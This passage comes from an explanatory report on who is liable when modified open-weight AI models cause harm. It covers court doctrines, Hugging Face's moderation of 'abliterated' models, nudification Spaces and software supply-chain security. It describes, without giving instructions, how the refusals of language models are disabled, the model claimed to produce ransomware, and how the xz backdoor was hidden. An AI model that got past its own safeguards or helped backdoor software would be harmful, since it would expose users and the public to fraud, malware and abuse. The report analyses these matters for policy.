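US courts have sometimes held people liable without proof of which of them caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards Charles Summers at about the same time, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it. California's supreme court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet wasn't his, a rule called alternative liability.

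The rule would help Marta if, for example, two known people had made equally unsafe merges and the firm had no record of which one it used. Both people would need to have been careless, and she would normally have to bring both to court. In fact, she knows which merge the firm used but not who nightjar7 is.

The second doctrine, market-share liability, comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell developed a tumour she blamed on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. Around 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The same court allowed her to sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it couldn't have made the pills.

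If a victim wins $100,000 and the companies in court had 60% and 20% of the market, they pay $60,000 and $20,000. In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the court confirmed that each company pays only its own share, so the victim doesn't get the remaining $20,000.

This approach would be hard to apply to modified models. All DES pills had the same formula, so a company's sales were a fair measure of the risk it had created. Merged models can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and download counts include people who never use the file. The anonymous makers and their shares of the market would also be missing from the case. Sindell could name many of the manufacturers but couldn't match one to the pills. Marta may be able to match the firm's file exactly to packrat's upload by comparing hashes (short codes calculated from a file's contents), but she can't name the person behind it.

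The doctrine might fit a little better if several known redistributors had posted identical copies and the firm couldn't tell which one it had downloaded. But the redistributors didn't create the defect, and any who didn't know about it may have done nothing wrong. Courts have also been reluctant to extend the doctrine. Pennsylvania's supreme court refused to apply it to lead paint in 1997, although Wisconsin's adopted a similar approach for lead pigment in 2005.

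### Are instructions protected as speech?

Someone who publishes only a technique has more protection in the US than someone who sells a product based on it. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. Courts would probably treat a post on merging models similarly.

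The First Amendment usually gives even instructions for causing harm some protection, but that protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a murderer had followed a manual for contract killers, and the victims' families sued its publisher. The publisher conceded, for the sake of argument, that it had intended to help criminals, and the appeals court ruled that the First Amendment didn't block the families' claim. A person who explains safeguard removal in general terms is in a much stronger legal position than one who helps a particular user plan a fraud.

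Computer code falls somewhere in between. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the program also had a practical function. By that reasoning, weights should get less protection than a recipe, because nobody can read an idea directly from billions of numbers and people download weights to run them. The question doesn't seem settled, though, and a researcher who publishes weights for others to study would have a better argument for protection than a business that sells them.

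Under these cases, nightjar7 faces the least legal risk for explaining the merge and more for uploading it. The EU similarly distinguishes between information and software, but for different legal reasons.

### A proposed rule for developers

The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is still only a discussion draft, with one Republican backer.

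The rule might not help Marta even if it became law. She was the firm's customer, so she may not count as a third party, and the app gave her advice rather than taking an action itself. The rule seems better suited to an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer. For modified models, its effect would depend heavily on who counts as the developer. If only the company that trained the original counts, victims would have someone to sue, but that company might have to pay for changes it couldn't prevent. If nightjar7 counts too, victims would still have to find nightjar7 before they could sue over those changes.

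### Who could be sued?

The table applies these rules to Marta's injury. The EU column covers liability without fault under the new directive, assuming her country has put it into national law.

| Possible defendant | EU | United States | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm that sells the app | Yes, as manufacturer | Yes, for negligence and probably for a defective product | It may be bankrupt, and purely financial losses are hard to recover |
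| Nightjar7, who merged the models | Probably not, if non-commercial | Possibly, for negligence | Nobody knows who it is, and it may have no money |
| Packrat, who compressed the result | Probably not, if non-commercial | Unlikely without knowledge of the defect | Nobody knows who it is, and it may have done nothing wrong |
| The original developer | Uncertain, depends on whether an open licence counts as consent | Difficult, because others made the dangerous change | It is easy to find but may not be liable |
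| A shop that resells the app | Yes, if no liable company in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name one or its own supplier within a month | Often, as a seller, if the app counts as a product | Naming a supplier in time ends its liability in the EU, even if that supplier can't pay |
| The author of a merging recipe | No, because information isn't a product | Unlikely, unless the author intended to help someone cause harm | The recipe stays in use and nobody is liable for it |

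## What are hosting platforms answerable for?

Hugging Face probably wouldn't owe Marta any compensation, but it could take down nightjar7's model without knowing who nightjar7 is. The law mostly requires hosts to act once someone has told them about illegal material. Hosts' own rules go further than the law, but hosts don't always enforce them.

### What a host can and can't control

A host decides who may open an account and can close accounts. It can add a warning label to a model, scan its files, rank it lower in search results or delete it. It can also require people to log in or accept conditions before they download a model. According to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the company Protect AI scans models hosted on Hugging Face for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading.

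Most of this control ends with the download, because the host can't reach copies that people have saved or uploaded elsewhere.

A host has more control if it also runs the model. Hugging Face offers "Spaces", which are applications that people use in a browser and that often run on Hugging Face's own computers. If the company switches off a Space, users lose access to it immediately, although its author may be able to move it to another site.

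### What the rules forbid

Hugging Face's content policy, dated 10 April 2025, lets the company remove content and suspend accounts. Users can complain by e-mail or go to an outside dispute body. One clause, apparently for Australian users, requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that others will use their files to make child abuse or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to the policy by its latest capture on 21 October 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*).

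The table compares this policy with those of GitHub and Civitai, a site mainly for image models.

| Host | Malicious files | Models without safeguards | Sexual deepfake tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Forbidden | No specific ban, but forbidden if designed for attacks | No sexual content without consent or involving minors |
| GitHub | Forbidden if they support active attacks, but security research is allowed | No specific ban | No projects that are for making intimate images without consent, or that encourage it |
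| Civitai | Scanned for viruses and hidden code | Less relevant, as most are image models | No models of real people, sexual or not |

Ollama's registry is looser in practice. It has long included models with "uncensored" in their names, so Ollama evidently doesn't consider missing refusals a reason to remove a model. The registry also still had a copy of one of Root0ne's infected models after Hugging Face disabled the original.

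These rules depend largely on what a file is for. The purpose is easy to determine for a trojan, but much harder for a model that answers every question, because the same model can summarise a violent novel or help with fraud.

Even a clear rule needs someone to enforce it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on Hugging Face for making pornographic images of female celebrities. Many had explicit file names, so a simple search could have found them.

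### The model that Hugging Face removed

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", a common term for a model whose refusals someone has disabled. These were about 0.2% of the site's models. 10a Labs had earlier counted more, 12,360 repositories, probably because it also searched names and included many compressed copies.

In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that the user Audnai had advertised in its name as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found in November that Audnai still offered an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 and another GLM-5.3 without the usual safeguards, though users had to accept conditions to get the GLM-5.3 files. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging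 Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

The policy forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The removed model's name nearly stated such a purpose, but so did the description of the derivative that stayed up. The policy's wording therefore can't fully explain why only one was removed. Perhaps somebody had reported only that one.

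If Hugging Face does judge models by their names, an uploader can avoid removal by choosing a less suggestive one. The weights would be just as dangerous, and moderators and researchers would find them harder to spot. It would be better to judge a model by what somebody trained it to do. Fine-tuning a model on examples of malware is much stronger evidence of a malicious purpose than disabling its refusals, which leaves a general model that answers more questions.

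Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that free distribution makes the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but thinks offering the finished models to everyone is different. 10a Labs' data on Ollama partly supports his view, since application developers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install.

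Weidmann, who wrote the tool that removes safeguards with one command, replies that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". He has some support from 10a Labs, which classed only a quarter of the applications built on such models as explicitly malicious. GLM-5.3's safeguards were also so weak that removing a modified copy may do little to protect anyone. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the method possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn".

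The critics have a stronger case than the tool-makers on models marketed for attacks, because a legitimate security tester loses little if the host asks for some evidence of who they are and what they are testing. Their case is weaker than the tool-makers' on the thousands of general models advertised only as not refusing requests.

### Who will set the policy?

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) announced the agreement on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. He promised that the site would stay open to models from every developer and said Nvidia could help improve safety and model evaluation. The announcement contains no plan for models without safeguards.

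Nvidia's deal for Hugging Face hasn't closed and still needed regulators' approval as of 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). The US Justice Department is asking whether Nvidia could gain control of an important distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Those questions concern competition, and approval wouldn't settle what the site should host. For now, Hugging Face is responsible for its own moderation.

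### When the host also runs the model

The case for holding Hugging Face responsible is stronger for Spaces than for downloads. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European non-profit AI Forensics, examined the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task. A language model read the source code of nearly 500 of these Spaces. Only 3% checked the images or videos they produced, and none checked what the user submitted. Bouchaud also asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven did so.

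The researchers then set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but always returned an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which about 790 (73%) were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise a person in the submitted picture, and 6.7% involved a minor.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise the Spaces for sexual use, but the true share could be lower. People who got an error may have reworded the request and tried again, which would count as a new request. People whom other tools had refused may also have been especially likely to try an unfamiliar one. It's also unclear how many of the pictures showed real people. But even a much lower share would give the host good reason to expect misuse.

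Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to Hugging Face two days after the study came out. She noted that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in safeguards among some developers, but had reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform wasn't technically possible. She asked what the company had tried, and which duties belonged to it, to the author of a Space and to the developer of the model.

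Filtering the output of every Space would be difficult, because authors write their own code and a Space may produce text, sound, video or something else. But it seems feasible for Hugging Face to require every public image-editing Space to include a checker for explicit images, such as the free one that a few authors already use. The checker would make mistakes, and it would also need to check the original photograph if the host wanted to allow consensual adult images.

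### Notices under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to most hosts since February 2024. A host isn't liable for illegal material that a user has stored unless the host knows about the material or, for damages claims, knows of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps this protection only if it quickly removes the material or blocks access. Even if the host loses the protection, a victim still needs some other law that makes the host liable. The Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on hosts to monitor what they store.

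Hosts must provide an easy electronic way to report illegal material. A notice should explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location and normally include the sender's name and e-mail address. If a careful host could tell from the notice that the material is illegal, without detailed legal research, the host counts as knowing about it. The host then has to decide promptly, tell the sender what it decided, and give the uploader reasons for any removal.

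Suppose a security researcher sends Hugging Face two notices. The first reports a trojan in a file and gives the exact position of the malicious code. The illegality is fairly obvious, so the company has to act. The second reports that nightjar7's merged model has lost some of its safeguards. No general EU law forbids publishing such a model, so Hugging Face can leave it up. It could still ask nightjar7 to add a warning as a matter of its own policy.

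Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This works well for a broken file, because other users can see the warning. It works much less well for someone who has found a model that makes sexual images of her and doesn't want to draw attention to it. Hassan asked Hugging Face how such a person can notify the company.

The Act sets no fixed deadline for removal. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with new US and UK rules that require platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours. The paper also points out that the Act's strongest duties apply only to the largest platforms, while most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often outside the EU.

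A platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Huang says Hugging Face has more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators worldwide. This suggests that the site could dominate its field and still fall below the threshold, but it doesn't settle the question, because visitors without accounts can count as users too.

Public authorities can also press for action. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that, after the AI Forensics study, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the French police's reporting service and the media regulator Arcom. A referral asks those bodies to examine the matter and isn't a finding that the company broke the law.

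### Whom does the nudification ban bind?

The EU's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, is part of the AI Act. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, the day Euronews published *L’UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026). Bouchaud and Semenzin describe the ban as covering AI systems designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against making them. It also covers AI-generated child abuse material. The safeguards requirement matters most for ordinary image editors, whose makers never intended them for undressing people.

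The Act's prohibitions bind providers, who put a system on the EU market or into service, and deployers, who use one. A firm that sells a nudification app is therefore bound even if it built the app on a stranger's model. An open licence is no defence, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

Bouchaud and Semenzin add that the ban targets users who create the images. However, the Act's general definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for private, non-professional purposes. Criminal law will probably matter more for them. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalize producing such images and then making them public.

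A host doesn't become a provider merely by storing someone's file. The Act also distinguishes models from systems, and a file of weights normally becomes part of a system only when someone adds an interface or other software. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, warns that the ban could fail to address the problem because the tools don't have to be apps. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models explicitly.

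A Space is easier to classify as a system because people can use it directly. Its author is the most likely provider, though a hobbyist might argue that they weren't supplying it commercially. Hugging Face could argue that it only rents out the computer. A regulator might answer that the company also lists the Space, ranks it and often pays for the computing. Whoever the provider is, a tool that breaks the ban is illegal, and a clear notice about the tool would oblige Hugging Face to act under the Digital Services Act.

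### Immunity in the United States

US law protects hosts more strongly than EU law does. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), courts can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this rule to protect the company even though the victim had told it about an anonymous user's false posts. In the EU, a notice like that could have ended the host's protection.

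The immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property. It also doesn't cover information that the service helped to create. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website lost its immunity for questions about sex, family status and sexual orientation because it had written them and required users to answer.

If nightjar7 uploads a model, Hugging Face can argue that the file is information from somebody else, and it would probably win. When a model runs in a Space, it generates a new image on the host's computer. The user wrote the prompt, the Space's author chose the model and the original developer trained it. Courts haven't settled whether supplying the computer is enough to make the host a co-creator.

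Ranking could also weaken the immunity. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations to a child were the company's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them. Bouchaud and Semenzin found their nine image-editing tools through Hugging Face's default ranking. A victim could argue that the site had promoted the tools, although a ranking that is the same for everyone is less personalized than TikTok's feed. Even if the host lost immunity, the victim would have to show that it had broken a legal duty.

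The 48-hour rule comes from the Take It Down Act (2025). It covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Because the rule applies to images and not to the models that can produce them, a victim can demand the removal of each picture but can't use this law to demand the removal of the model that made it.

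### What creators think they are responsible for

For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people who make image models as individuals and share them online. Each interview lasted 75 to 90 minutes. The participants were all adults living in the US, including designers, engineers, students, a hairdresser and a physiotherapist. Many made models for anime characters or portraits.

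The creators generally supported rules against explicit harms, but they didn't know how to verify that a model was safe. Most had fine-tuned somebody else's model, and they were unsure how much responsibility belonged to the original developer, themselves and later users. In practice they relied on their own judgement and feedback from their audience.

The creators also wanted protection for themselves, including recognition of what they had added to a model and clearer legal ownership. Some used tools for crediting sources mainly to build a reputation. Credit requirements could be easier to introduce because creators already have this reason to put their names on good work. But wanting a good reputation gives them much less reason to name themselves as the source of something harmful.

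Kang and colleagues found that community norms influenced the creators' sense of responsibility more than formal policies did. Six of the 19 creators reported sharing models only in private groups on the chat service Discord. The rules of Hugging Face or Civitai would affect them only indirectly, for example through the models they downloaded.

The sample is small, and people who agree to a long interview about responsible AI may be more conscientious than average. The study also didn't cover people who remove safeguards from language models. It is good evidence that well-meaning creators are unsure of their duties, but it can't show how common such creators are.

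### Would stricter rules work?

Hosts could check uploaders' identities, require them to declare parent models, or automatically remove copies of files they have already banned.

An identity check would make it harder for someone to post malware, lose the account and return under a new name, though a serious criminal could use a stolen identity. It would do less about models without safeguards, since their makers often break no law and some, like Weidmann, already use their real names. It would mostly burden people with harmless reasons for using a pseudonym, such as someone who doesn't want their employer to know about a hobby.

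Checking only uploaders would cost less than checking every user. If a check cost $2, checking the 247,838 model authors that Choksi and colleagues counted would cost about $500,000, compared with $36 million for 18 million users. The number of authors has presumably grown since that count. Some creators might respond by moving to private Discord groups, with even less oversight.

A compulsory declaration would mainly catch omissions by people who know the parent model but haven't bothered to name it. If a host removed a dangerous model, it could find and check the declared descendants. Xu and colleagues' simulation suggests that such a rule would help a great deal only if it covered most of the site. Declarations could be false, so the host would also need to compare some of the weights. Even a correct declaration wouldn't show whether someone had removed a model's safeguards.

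This rule would be hardest on hobbyists working with old or badly documented files. Choksi and colleagues cite research finding that only 31% of models specified a licence and 14% declared their training data. Many uploaders therefore aren't used to filling in such fields. A host could reduce the burden by accepting "unknown" as an answer and showing it clearly to users, which would be better than encouraging people to guess.

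File matching is the easiest of the three to automate. A host calculates the hash of a banned file and blocks any new upload with the same hash. One hash would have been enough to find all three identical copies of the infected Qwen model.

Hosts could also share lists of the models they delete. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its policy in May 2025, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded many of them to Hugging Face. Reporters traced the re-uploads using two researchers' spreadsheet of the deleted models. If Civitai had given other hosts the hashes of the deleted files, they could have blocked exact copies at upload. They would still have needed to decide whether the models broke their own rules, since Civitai's ban is broader than Hugging Face's.

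However, changing a single byte of a file changes its hash. Compression changes it too, so a model in its original form and the 13 formats Kurt tested would have at least 14 different hashes. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* reports that deleted nudification apps sometimes reappear soon afterwards, and exact hash matching would miss a slightly altered version.

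A host could look for similar weights instead of identical files, but this would affect many more innocent people. Removing safeguards can change a model so little that it still closely resembles the lawful original and other people's harmless versions. A search broad enough to find every altered copy might therefore flag those too. The host would have to test the flagged models before deleting any, and their makers would need a quick way to appeal.

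## What does open-source software security teach?

Anyone may read, change and share the source code of open-source software. Volunteers write much of it, some of them under invented names, and companies build it into products they sell. Programmers have therefore long had to rely on components from people like nightjar7, whom nobody could find if something went wrong, and in 2024 that reliance nearly led to a disaster.

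### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files. Lasse Collin began developing it with others in 2005 and was still maintaining it as an unpaid hobby in 2021. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

On 29 October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless patch. Useful patches followed. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reports that in April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that Collin was slow to accept Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four of the patches. In June Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was only a hobby. A "Dennis Ens" then asked why he didn't hand the project over to someone else. Many of the critics' e-mail addresses have never turned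 up anywhere else, even in data breaches, so these critics were probably invented to pressure him.

It worked, and by the end of June Collin was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer". In December 2022 Tan began adding code directly. The Intercept (2024) points out that a co-maintainer could do this without anyone's approval. Tan published their first release in March 2023 and two days later redirected an automatic bug-finding service's reports to their own address.

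The backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on other people's computers without logging in. It worked through sshd, the program that lets administrators log in to a Linux machine remotely. sshd doesn't need xz, but Debian, Fedora and some other systems had modified sshd to load another library, which loaded xz.

Tan hid the backdoor in two parts. On 23 February 2024, Tan added the code to the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. A compression program needs such files, and people can't read them like source code. The next day Tan published version 5.6.0 as a release archive, the bundle from which Linux distributors build their packages. It included a build script that wasn't in the repository. When a distributor built a package, the script extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the xz library. Release archives often contain generated files that the repository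 lacks, so the extra script didn't look suspicious.

Debian and Fedora put the new version into their test releases, and more accounts with no history urged Debian to adopt an update. Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that logins on his Debian test system were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and privately warned Debian on 28 March, and Debian withdrew the version that day. Freund (2024) published his findings the next day in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 34 days after version 5.6.0 came out.

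Nobody has publicly established who Tan was. Distributors could still remove the backdoor quickly, because they only needed to know which versions contained it. But as far as anyone knows, Tan lost only the account and two years of work.

### Why didn't a good record prove more?

Tan wrote more than 500 patches for several projects, according to *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025). *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) reports that only eight changes to xz contained malicious code. Most of the rest looked like ordinary work by an enthusiastic volunteer.

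A record like this shows that someone is competent and has behaved well so far. A patient attacker can have the same record as an honest volunteer until the day of the attack. Long-serving volunteers could even be a slightly riskier group than newcomers. Suppose 100,000 people start contributing to small projects and 10 of them are attackers. Most honest people lose interest, and only about 5,000 are still there after two years. Five of the attackers stay, because someone is paying them. The share of attackers has risen from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

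These numbers are invented, but a rate of one in 1,000 would be a reason to keep checking diligent volunteers' work, though not to distrust them in general. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) asks whether contribution records could reveal other people like Tan. This seems difficult, since most newcomers who eagerly offer to help with everything have no hidden motive.

*S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) describes a government meeting on software security. Participants said that buyers of closed software have to trust the company that sells it, while trust in open-source software depends on the code and the process that produced it. They still wanted to know who was involved. In the case of xz, the process had come to depend on one person.

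*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) suggests requiring two of three people, such as the maintainer, someone from a Linux distributor and an outside auditor, to approve each release. Nobody has tested this on a reconstruction of the attack. A second person can also miss things, as Collin seems to have done when he accepted one of Tan's changes without noticing a tiny typo that switched off a security feature. The project would also have to make sure the approvers were different people, since whoever was behind Tan apparently had several other invented names. It wouldn't need their legal names, but it would need some evidence, such as somebody having met them.

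### A transferred package and an honest mistake

The attack on event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, took much less patience. The package's author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it, and in 2018 he gave control to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. The new owner soon added a component designed to steal bitcoin from users of a particular wallet program.

Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, was a flaw in Log4j, a Java library that programs use to log events. Log4j had a feature that could fetch data from an address contained in the text it was logging. An attacker could type a suitable address into a login form, and the program behind the form might then download and run the attacker's code. Log4j's developers were well known and had meant no harm. The hardest part of the response was finding all the programs that contained Log4j, and knowing who had written it didn't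 help with that.

### What each safeguard proves

To sign a file digitally, a developer calculates its hash and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved that exact file, but not that the file is safe. Tan was entitled to sign xz releases. Less than an hour after Freund's post, Liguori (2024) warned in a reply that Tan clearly had the signing key and could have altered older archives too.

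Keys are also a nuisance to look after. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, describe how the free service Sigstore avoids this. The developer logs in through an existing account, for example with Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for ten minutes, that links the account to a new key. The developer signs the file, records the signature in a permanent public log and can then throw the key away. Someone who stole the account could do the same, but the real owner can check the log for signatures they didn't make. The account may be pseudonymous.

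A build record shows how somebody turned source code into a finished file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely known standard for such records, which identify the source, the build service and the settings. At SLSA's lowest level, developers may produce the record themselves. At higher levels, a hosted service generates and signs it, with protections against tampering by the developer.

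Tan's attack might have been harder if an independent service had built the release archive from the repository. Tan would then have had to put the malicious script in the repository, where other people could have noticed it, although the test files would still have looked harmless.

A stronger check is to build the file again and compare the bytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of packages came out identical in continuous tests of one Debian release. But rebuilding Debian's xz package from Tan's archive would have reproduced the backdoor, because the archive already contained it.

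A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, usually with their versions and licences. A supplier can leave something out, so the list proves little by itself. It is mainly useful after somebody discovers a flaw. A company with complete lists could have searched them for Log4j, or for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, instead of inspecting every program it used.

People also need to know that they are talking about the same flaw, so the CVE system (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers publicly known flaws. Authorised organisations assign the numbers. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, assigned CVE-2024-3094 to the xz backdoor. Log4Shell is CVE-2021-44228. A number shows that one of these organisations has recognised a particular flaw, but not who was at fault, so the system works for both backdoors and honest mistakes.

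A contributor's certificate of origin is about copyright. Linux kernel developers introduced theirs in 2004. Contributors add a line with their name and e-mail address to each change, certifying that they wrote it or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's licence. This is only a promise, and an attacker could make it truthfully, because a person can own the copyright in a backdoor. The project asked for real names until 2023, when it began asking for a "known identity", which allows an established pseudonym but not an anonymous contribution.

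None of these safeguards requires a legal name. Signatures and certificates of origin are more useful when contributors keep the same identity, because people can then connect one contribution with the next. A bill of materials and a CVE number require only a reliable name for the software.

### Who has to check the components?

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places most of its duties on companies that sell software and devices that connect to a network or to another device. It places no duties on people who contribute code to an open-source project that somebody else is responsible for.

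The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the people responsible for a project are those who publish it and control its development and releases. The Act still doesn't apply to such a person if they are an individual who gives the software away, and adding a donation link doesn't normally change that. The Act does apply if they charge for the software, and it can apply if they require users' personal data for purposes unrelated to security or compatibility. It would not have applied to Collin or Tan, even though Tan controlled the releases.

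An open-source steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that gives long-term support to free software intended for commercial use. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) lists a steward's duties as carrying out a security strategy, reporting vulnerabilities and cooperating with regulators. The law firm BCLP adds that the reporting duty covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Stewards can't be fined for breaking the Act.

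Manufacturers have much heavier duties. They must assess the security risks of the whole product, check the components they build in, including free ones, and draw up a bill of materials. They must also deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains it. The manufacturer must also deal with the problem in its own product, even if the maintainer has vanished.

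The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product has to send an early warning within 24 hours, TechInformed reports. The main duties, including the component checks, don't apply until 11 December 2027, so it is too early to tell how carefully companies will carry them out. Many companies could end up checking the same free component separately. *Article 25 Security attestation of free and open-source software* (2024) allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for assessing such software, which could let manufacturers share the work.

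Like the product liability rules, this law makes the firm that sells a product responsible for parts it didn't write. It would help Marta less, because it addresses cybersecurity problems, such as a trojan in the model file, rather than bad advice about drains. It is less clear whether weights count as a software component, since the Act defines software as computer code, but the firm would still have to consider them when it assessed the risks of the whole app.

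### Signing a model

Developers can sign model files with the same tools. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a free program for this in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Signing doesn't take long. On a powerful machine, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed a Llama model with 8 billion weights in about 1.5 seconds and one with 405 billion in 32 minutes.

Whether people sign models depends heavily on the hosting site. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. Google's site Kaggle has tested signing models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF. Hugging Face lets people sign their changes with their own keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models used this. The pattern is similar for software registries. Maven Central, the main registry for Java, requires signatures. On the Python registry PyPI they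 were optional and few people used them, and in 2023 PyPI stopped supporting that kind of signature. Hobbyists will probably sign models in large numbers only if the site does it for them. A site could do this for nightjar7 as easily as for NVIDIA, since it only has to verify the account.

However, a signature on the original model doesn't cover the compressed copies that many people run. A redistributor can sign a compressed copy, but that signature shows only who approved the copy, not whether it matches the original. To check that, someone has to compress the original again and compare the result with the copy.

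Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories in the GGUF format in August 2026. For 148 of them, the full weights and any calibration data used for the compression (measurements that help determine which weights need the most precision) appeared to be publicly available. But none of the 198 recorded the full software and hardware setup, so nobody could repeat the compression from the records alone and be sure of getting the same file.

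The setup matters because computers round differently. Suppose a program calculates 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.7 and keeps two significant digits. If it rounds after the multiplication, 1.69 becomes 1.7 and the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is −0.01. During compression, such a difference can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers.

Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate 4-bit copies by bartowski, a redistributor who publishes the calibration data and states which version of llama.cpp made each file. The table below shows how many arrays of weights each model has and how many came out identical on a computer with an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs.

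| Model | Tables of weights | Identical, using the published description | Identical, using the exact compression format of each table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 363 | 263 | 363 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 170 | 170 |

For the first three models, the description listed only "Q4_K_M", a standard 4-bit setting, but bartowski had stored some tables more precisely than that setting normally does. The formats for Qwen2.5-7B were already right, but it came from an older version of llama.cpp whose results depend more on the processor, and Liu and Tsai never found the right setup.

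On a computer with an Arm processor, they also had to change how the program rounds. This made the 4-bit copies of the Qwen3.5 models identical on both kinds of computer. In a test on another model, the rounding change had no measurable effect on quality. Redistributors could therefore make many new copies checkable by publishing a few more settings. Packrat could do this without giving a name. The check would show that packrat had compressed nightjar7's model faithfully, but the model would still lack the safeguards.

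### Listing what went into a model

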